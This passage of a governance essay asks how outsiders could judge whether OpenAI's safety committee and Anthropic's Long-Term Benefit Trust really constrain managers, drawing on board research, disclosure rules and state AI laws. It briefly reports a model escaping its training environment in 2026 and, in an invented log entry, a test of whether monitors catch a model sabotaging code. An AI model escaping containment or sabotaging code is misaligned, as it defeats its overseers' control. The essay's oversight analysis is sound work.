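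Some decisions never reached a vote. When one company had to replace a major strategic partner, its chief executive chose the new one himself and told the board as an update. The directors approved only the legal papers, two meetings later. Similarly, if managers treat a model release as an ordinary product decision, directors have no proposal to reject.

### How often would a refusal become public?

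The same study gives a small clue about v. Four of the 11 companies replaced their chief executive, or were doing so, during the year covered. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach found that at least two of these departures could have looked voluntary to outsiders although the board had forced them. One chief executive was good at launching projects but bad at running the company day to day. When the operating figures got worse, he stopped reporting them to the board. Several directors told him they wanted someone else, and he found a good job at another firm. The public saw only a standard announcement thanking him for his contribution.

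Even if the board had openly forced out the other two, outsiders would have learned of only half the forced departures. Four cases are far too few for a reliable estimate. But a company can hide only why its chief executive left, not the departure itself. It can hide a refused release completely if it never announced the model, so v is probably lower for releases than for chief executives.

The SSC's delays also suggest a low v, because the public learned of the committee's role in them only through Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman*. Some of the delays may not have been forced changes, however. Ellen Aprill, the nonprofit tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" because companies don't have to publish much.

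### When there is no veto to observe

The arithmetic so far applies only if the mission-holder could have refused a release. The SSC has been able to delay releases since September 2024, but the Trust appears to have no formal veto over ordinary releases. Its record would therefore show no vetoes whether it was effective or powerless, so their absence shouldn't change the reader's view of which it is.

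The Wall Street Journal article in Bilanz mentions undisclosed rules, which might include a veto over releases. If they do, the absence of a publicly known veto would be slightly stronger evidence. But a company that keeps the rules secret may well keep their use secret too, so v would be low and the belief would hardly change.

The one known exception is the Trust's right to refuse approval when a Risk Report relies heavily on the danger of rivals' models. Even if three reports had needed the Trust's approval, with d at 0.05 and v at 0.2, the absence of a public refusal would lower a 50% belief only to 49%.

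For the Trust, it makes more sense to look for cases where it replaced directors, since it clearly has that power. The public would see a director leave but might not learn why, as with the departures at the Israeli companies.

### What would separate the two readings?

The most useful evidence would be a costly decision that management had publicly opposed. Managers are less likely to have wanted a costly decision anyway, and their public opposition would show what they preferred before the change. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (ABC News, 2026), a reprint of an Associated Press story, quotes Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, making a similar point. She expects the real test of Anthropic's mission to come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

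Suppose Anthropic's managers announce a launch date for a profitable model and defend it against critics. The trustees then object in public, and the company cancels the launch. If the chance of seeing this were 20% under an effective Trust and 2% under a powerless one, this single case would raise a reader's belief that the Trust is effective from 50% to 91%. The percentages are invented, but they show why one clear conflict would be stronger evidence than dozens of quiet decisions. A reader would still need to rule out the government as the cause, since the White House overrode Anthropic's managers in June 2026.

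A public objection that failed would be the strongest evidence for the sceptic's reading. If the trustees called a model too dangerous, the company released it anyway and the trustees replaced nobody, it would be hard to argue that managers feared them. A trustee's resignation in protest would also be evidence that the Trust had disagreed with managers and lost. Outsiders would learn much more from either event than from another year without a veto.

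Weingast and Moran's method could work without an open conflict. If managers anticipate the SSC's objections, a stricter committee should lead to more cautious plans, even if it never refuses anything. Paul Christiano's arrival in September 2026 is a poor test of this because a model escaped from its training environment less than two weeks later, which gave managers a separate reason for caution. A better comparison would need a change in the committee's membership while the managers, the rules and the known dangers stayed much the same, and far more decisions than outsiders can see now. Moe's objection would still apply if something else had changed at the same time.

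A takeover bid would be easier to observe, because both the offer and the board's answer would probably become public. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told ABC News that Elon Musk's offer for Twitter was so high that directors who distrusted Musk would still have breached their duties by refusing it. The directors of a public benefit corporation can weigh other interests against the price. If Anthropic's founders wanted to accept such an offer and the Trust's directors voted it down, the founders' wishes could not explain the refusal.

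## What is kept confidential, and what would reveal more?

Much of the evidence that would separate an effective mission-holder from a powerless one probably exists already, in files that outsiders can't read.

| Hidden material | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Meetings of both boards and the SSC | Meetings of the board, its safety and risk committee, and the trustees |
| Advice | What the SSC asks managers to change | What the trustees tell directors and managers |
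| Safety briefings | What managers tell the SSC before a release | What managers tell the trustees about training, tests and risks |
| Agreements | The contract behind the SSC's approval right | The Voting Agreement from before the listing, and parts of the contracts with large investors |

The most useful of these documents would be the plans managers brought to a briefing, because they would show what managers wanted before anyone objected.

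Former employees could supply some of the missing information, but both companies have used contracts that discouraged them from speaking. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Anthropic's severance agreements contained concealed non-disparagement and non-disclosure clauses. According to the post, the company relented only after people criticised OpenAI for a similar practice.

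### Is the Trust agreement still private?

Anthropic kept the agreement private for three years, then published it as part of its share sale. On 7 October 2026, loops urged the company to release it and guessed that the listing might lead to its release. On 22 October, Bilanz still described the Trust's terms as undisclosed. Four days later, Anthropic filed its prospectus with 33 exhibits. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists "the trust and founder agreements" among them, as Exhibits 99.1 and 99.2.

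The filing answers the main complaint in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, that nobody outside could check the terms. It rules out a role for the trustees in daily management. It also shows who could take part if, as Mowshowitz concluded, the founders need the employees' help to overrule the Trust. Rijo reports that employees who join a competitor lose their voting stock, so they would have no say in such a dispute. The filing also covers what happens if the Trust loses its Class T stock. According to KSL, directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose, even if the new holder had no duty to that mission.

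But an agreement doesn't record how people have used its rules. Readers can't learn from it what the trustees said about Mythos Preview, or whether anyone ever threatened to overrule them. The current terms also wouldn't show whether a few investors could have overruled the trustees in 2024, when the Trust chose its first director.

Rijo's inventory does not include the Voting Agreement, which loops thought might restrict the Trust's choice of directors. Such agreements usually end when a company lists its shares, so this one may no longer matter, though it could still explain some of the Trust's earlier appointments.

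Anthropic also blacked out large parts of its commercial contracts, as US rules allow for information that a company treats as confidential and considers immaterial to investors. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, but the targets are blacked out. Delaying a model for safety reasons could put some of that money at risk, and a manager could use that to argue against a delay. Outsiders can't tell how strong that argument would be.

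### How good are the reasons for secrecy?

Zico Kolter declined to discuss the SSC's decisions, saying its proceedings are confidential. The usual argument for confidentiality is that managers may tell overseers less if their words will be made public, and the OpenAI directors of 2023 showed how little a board can do when it isn't told enough. That is a good reason to keep individual remarks private for some years, but not to hide how often the SSC changed a plan, since publishing that number wouldn't reveal who said what.

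Security concerns justify even less secrecy. If a briefing describes a gap in a model's safeguards that attackers could use, the details should stay secret until engineers have closed it. But disclosing how many times the committee asked for changes last year would not help an attacker.

The harm to commercial plans depends more on when the information is disclosed. If a company disclosed in April that its overseers had held back a model, competitors could guess that its next launch was late, and investors would want to know about the delay too. Publishing the number of models held back after the end of the year would do much less damage, unless the company had only one major launch, in which case a count of one would identify the model.

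The most serious argument against publishing a count of the trustees' objections is legal exposure. If the trustees warned against a release, Anthropic went ahead, and someone used the model to attack a hospital, the victims' lawyers would want proof that the company had been warned. They would know from a published count that there was something to look for. But competent lawyers would ask about the trustees' advice anyway, and the company can protect its own lawyers' advice without hiding the count. The fear of lawsuits is a reason for careful wording and some delay, but not for permanently hiding whether the trustees ever objected.

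### Lawsuits and attorneys general

In *Musk v. Altman*, Kolter testified that the SSC had delayed models, but only two and a half years after Altman's firing. The lawyers were arguing about OpenAI's charitable purpose, so they had little reason to establish which models. The trial also came too early to cover the model escapes and training pauses of summer 2026.

Anthropic's stock market listing makes a comparable lawsuit easier to bring. Delaware law lets stockholders sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit against the public benefit. They need 2% of the shares in a private company, but in a listed company they need only 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the $1.5 trillion valuation KSL reported before the sale, 2% would have been worth $30 billion. Such a suit would have to survive an early attempt to dismiss it before it produced much testimony.

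Stockholders can also ask to inspect the minutes of the board and its committees if they have a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. Anthropic can insist that they keep what they read confidential. The right to inspect applies to the company's records, so it would probably not cover the minutes of meetings the trustees held on their own.

At OpenAI, California's attorney general has a more direct route, because the office supervises charitable assets and can demand records from the nonprofit without suing first. It could ask for a record of every request the SSC has made since 2024. But investigators usually keep such answers confidential unless the matter ends in a lawsuit or a settlement, so the public might not learn what the office finds.

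The public can read the annual tax returns of OpenAI's nonprofit. It has filed them on Form 990, which includes a yes-or-no question about whether the board and its committees kept minutes of their meetings.

No official is known to have an equivalent power over Anthropic's Trust. In October, loops noted that the Trust had no duty to make public filings about its agreement. The agreement became public because Anthropic was selling shares.

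### What Anthropic's listing changed

Since 19 November 2026 Anthropic has had to follow the US disclosure rules for listed companies. It must report a director's departure within four business days on a form called an 8-K. If the director resigned over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, and an executive knew this, Anthropic must describe the disagreement. The director can then write a letter disputing the description, and Anthropic must file that too.

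This would have helped in May 2026, when outsiders could only guess why Jay Kreps had left the board. Today Anthropic would have to report his exit, and it would find it hard to hide a dispute over a model without his help.

Removing directors is the Trust's main power, but the rule doesn't always require the company to explain a removal. The company has to give a reason if the removal is "for cause", meaning for misconduct or something similar. For other removals, it has to report only the fact and the date. So if the trustees removed a director for supporting a release they considered dangerous, the public might not learn why.

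The rule doesn't cover the trustees because they are not directors of Anthropic. If a trustee resigned in protest, the rule wouldn't require the company to report the reason. It also doesn't apply when a director loses an argument and stays.

Anthropic will have to tell stockholders each year how often its board and the board's audit, pay and nominations committees met. This requirement doesn't cover the safety and risk committee.

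### California's and New York's AI laws

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and describe the internal governance that makes sure staff follow it. They must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments with each new frontier model. OpenAI could meet the governance requirement by explaining what the SSC is for, and could publish the risk summaries without mentioning it. A company that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, but it doesn't have to disclose who opposed the change.

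SB 53's whistleblower rules could reveal more. They protect employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general or certain others. A company can't use a contract to stop them. It must also run an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with its officers and directors at least every quarter. The directors whom the Trust elects should hear some warnings that managers might not have passed on. Such warnings could have helped OpenAI's board in 2023.

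The law doesn't give the trustees or nonprofit board members the same protection, because they aren't employees. A safety researcher who knows that managers ignored the SSC could report it, but only if the facts amounted to a serious danger or a violation, and ignoring good advice may not amount to either. Reporting to the attorney general also doesn't make the facts public. From 2027 the attorney general's office must issue an annual report with anonymised totals, so the public will at least learn how many reports there were.

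New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, after amendments, largely follows California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California generally gives them 15 days. The act has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York have to rely on the state's general labour law, which protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

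Incident reports are also a poor source of evidence for a mission-holder's successes, because there may be no incident to report if the SSC stops a dangerous release.

### What the companies could publish

The easiest start would be a yearly count of the matters that managers referred to the SSC or the trustees, the plans that changed as a result, and the refusals. Anthropic could publish its count in its annual public benefit report, which already ends with a commentary from the Trust. On the web page for its *Public Benefit Report*, Anthropic promises to add to the record over time. In the report's foreword, Daniela Amodei wrote of the company's progress that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith" (Anthropic). Readers would learn much more from a reliable count of zero refusals than from the current lack of disclosure, because they would know that no refusal was being hidden.

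But a count treats a request for one more chart the same as a request that delays a model for two months. A log could separate them. The SSC or the trustees would write each entry when the decision was made and publish it some months later. Here is an invented entry for a committee like the SSC:

| Item | Log entry |
|---|---|
| Managers' plan, 3 March | Release Model K to all customers on 20 March; no further tests |
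| Committee's request, 9 March | Test again whether monitors can catch the model sabotaging code; no release before then |
| Managers' reply, 10 March | They think the first test was enough and would still release on 20 March, but will comply |
| Result | The second test found a gap; engineers repaired it; release on 24 April |
| Other pressures | No request from a regulator; no staff complaint; engineering work otherwise complete |
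| Withheld | Technical details of the gap |
| Signed, 30 April | Committee chair and the company's head of safety |
| Published | 30 October |

This account would support the highest grade, "documented", if the plan of 3 March and the reply of 10 March were attached. The reply matters most because it shows that managers would have released the model five weeks earlier. If the chair gave the same account from memory a year later, the grade would be "attributed by a named source".

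System cards could include a shorter statement of what the SSC or the trustees had asked for. Readers would get it at launch, when it is most useful. But a model that never launches may never get a system card, so this would miss the strongest cases. For example, such a statement might not have covered OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra.

Releasing minutes after a set time, perhaps five years, would give researchers far more evidence. But it would come too late to help anyone decide whether to trust the current SSC, and companies might respond by keeping less detailed minutes. Companies could also let an independent reader see the full record now, under a confidentiality agreement, and publish only whether the yearly count was accurate. This would work well for the Trust because its most important advice may never appear in the company's board minutes.

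The count and the log would work best together. Neither would be very useful if managers could decide which cases to include, so the SSC and the trustees should control the text. OpenAI could accept this as an addition to its agreement with California's attorney general, and Anthropic could write it into the Trust agreement.

### Would publicity make directors worse?

Directors who expect their discussions to become public may avoid saying anything that could embarrass them later, or may object for show. Some evidence comes from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. In 1993 members of its interest-rate committee learned that staff had kept transcripts of their meetings, and the Fed then agreed to publish them after five years. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, found that members became less willing to voice disagreement with the chair.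 Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, also found more conformity, but less experienced members seemed to prepare better, and on balance the evidence favoured openness.

The Fed publishes transcripts of what each person said. A count names nobody, and a log entry can give the committee's position without recording who disagreed, so publishing either should discourage awkward questions less than publishing transcripts does. Ben Bernanke, now an Anthropic trustee, chaired the Fed's committee from 2006 to 2014 knowing its transcripts would be published.

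A bigger problem is that the committee or managers could use the log to make oversight look more effective than it is. The committee could pad its record with trivial requests, or managers could submit a reckless first plan for the committee to object to. The log should therefore record what changed as well as what the committee asked for, and the independent reader should compare the managers' plan with engineering schedules from before the briefing.
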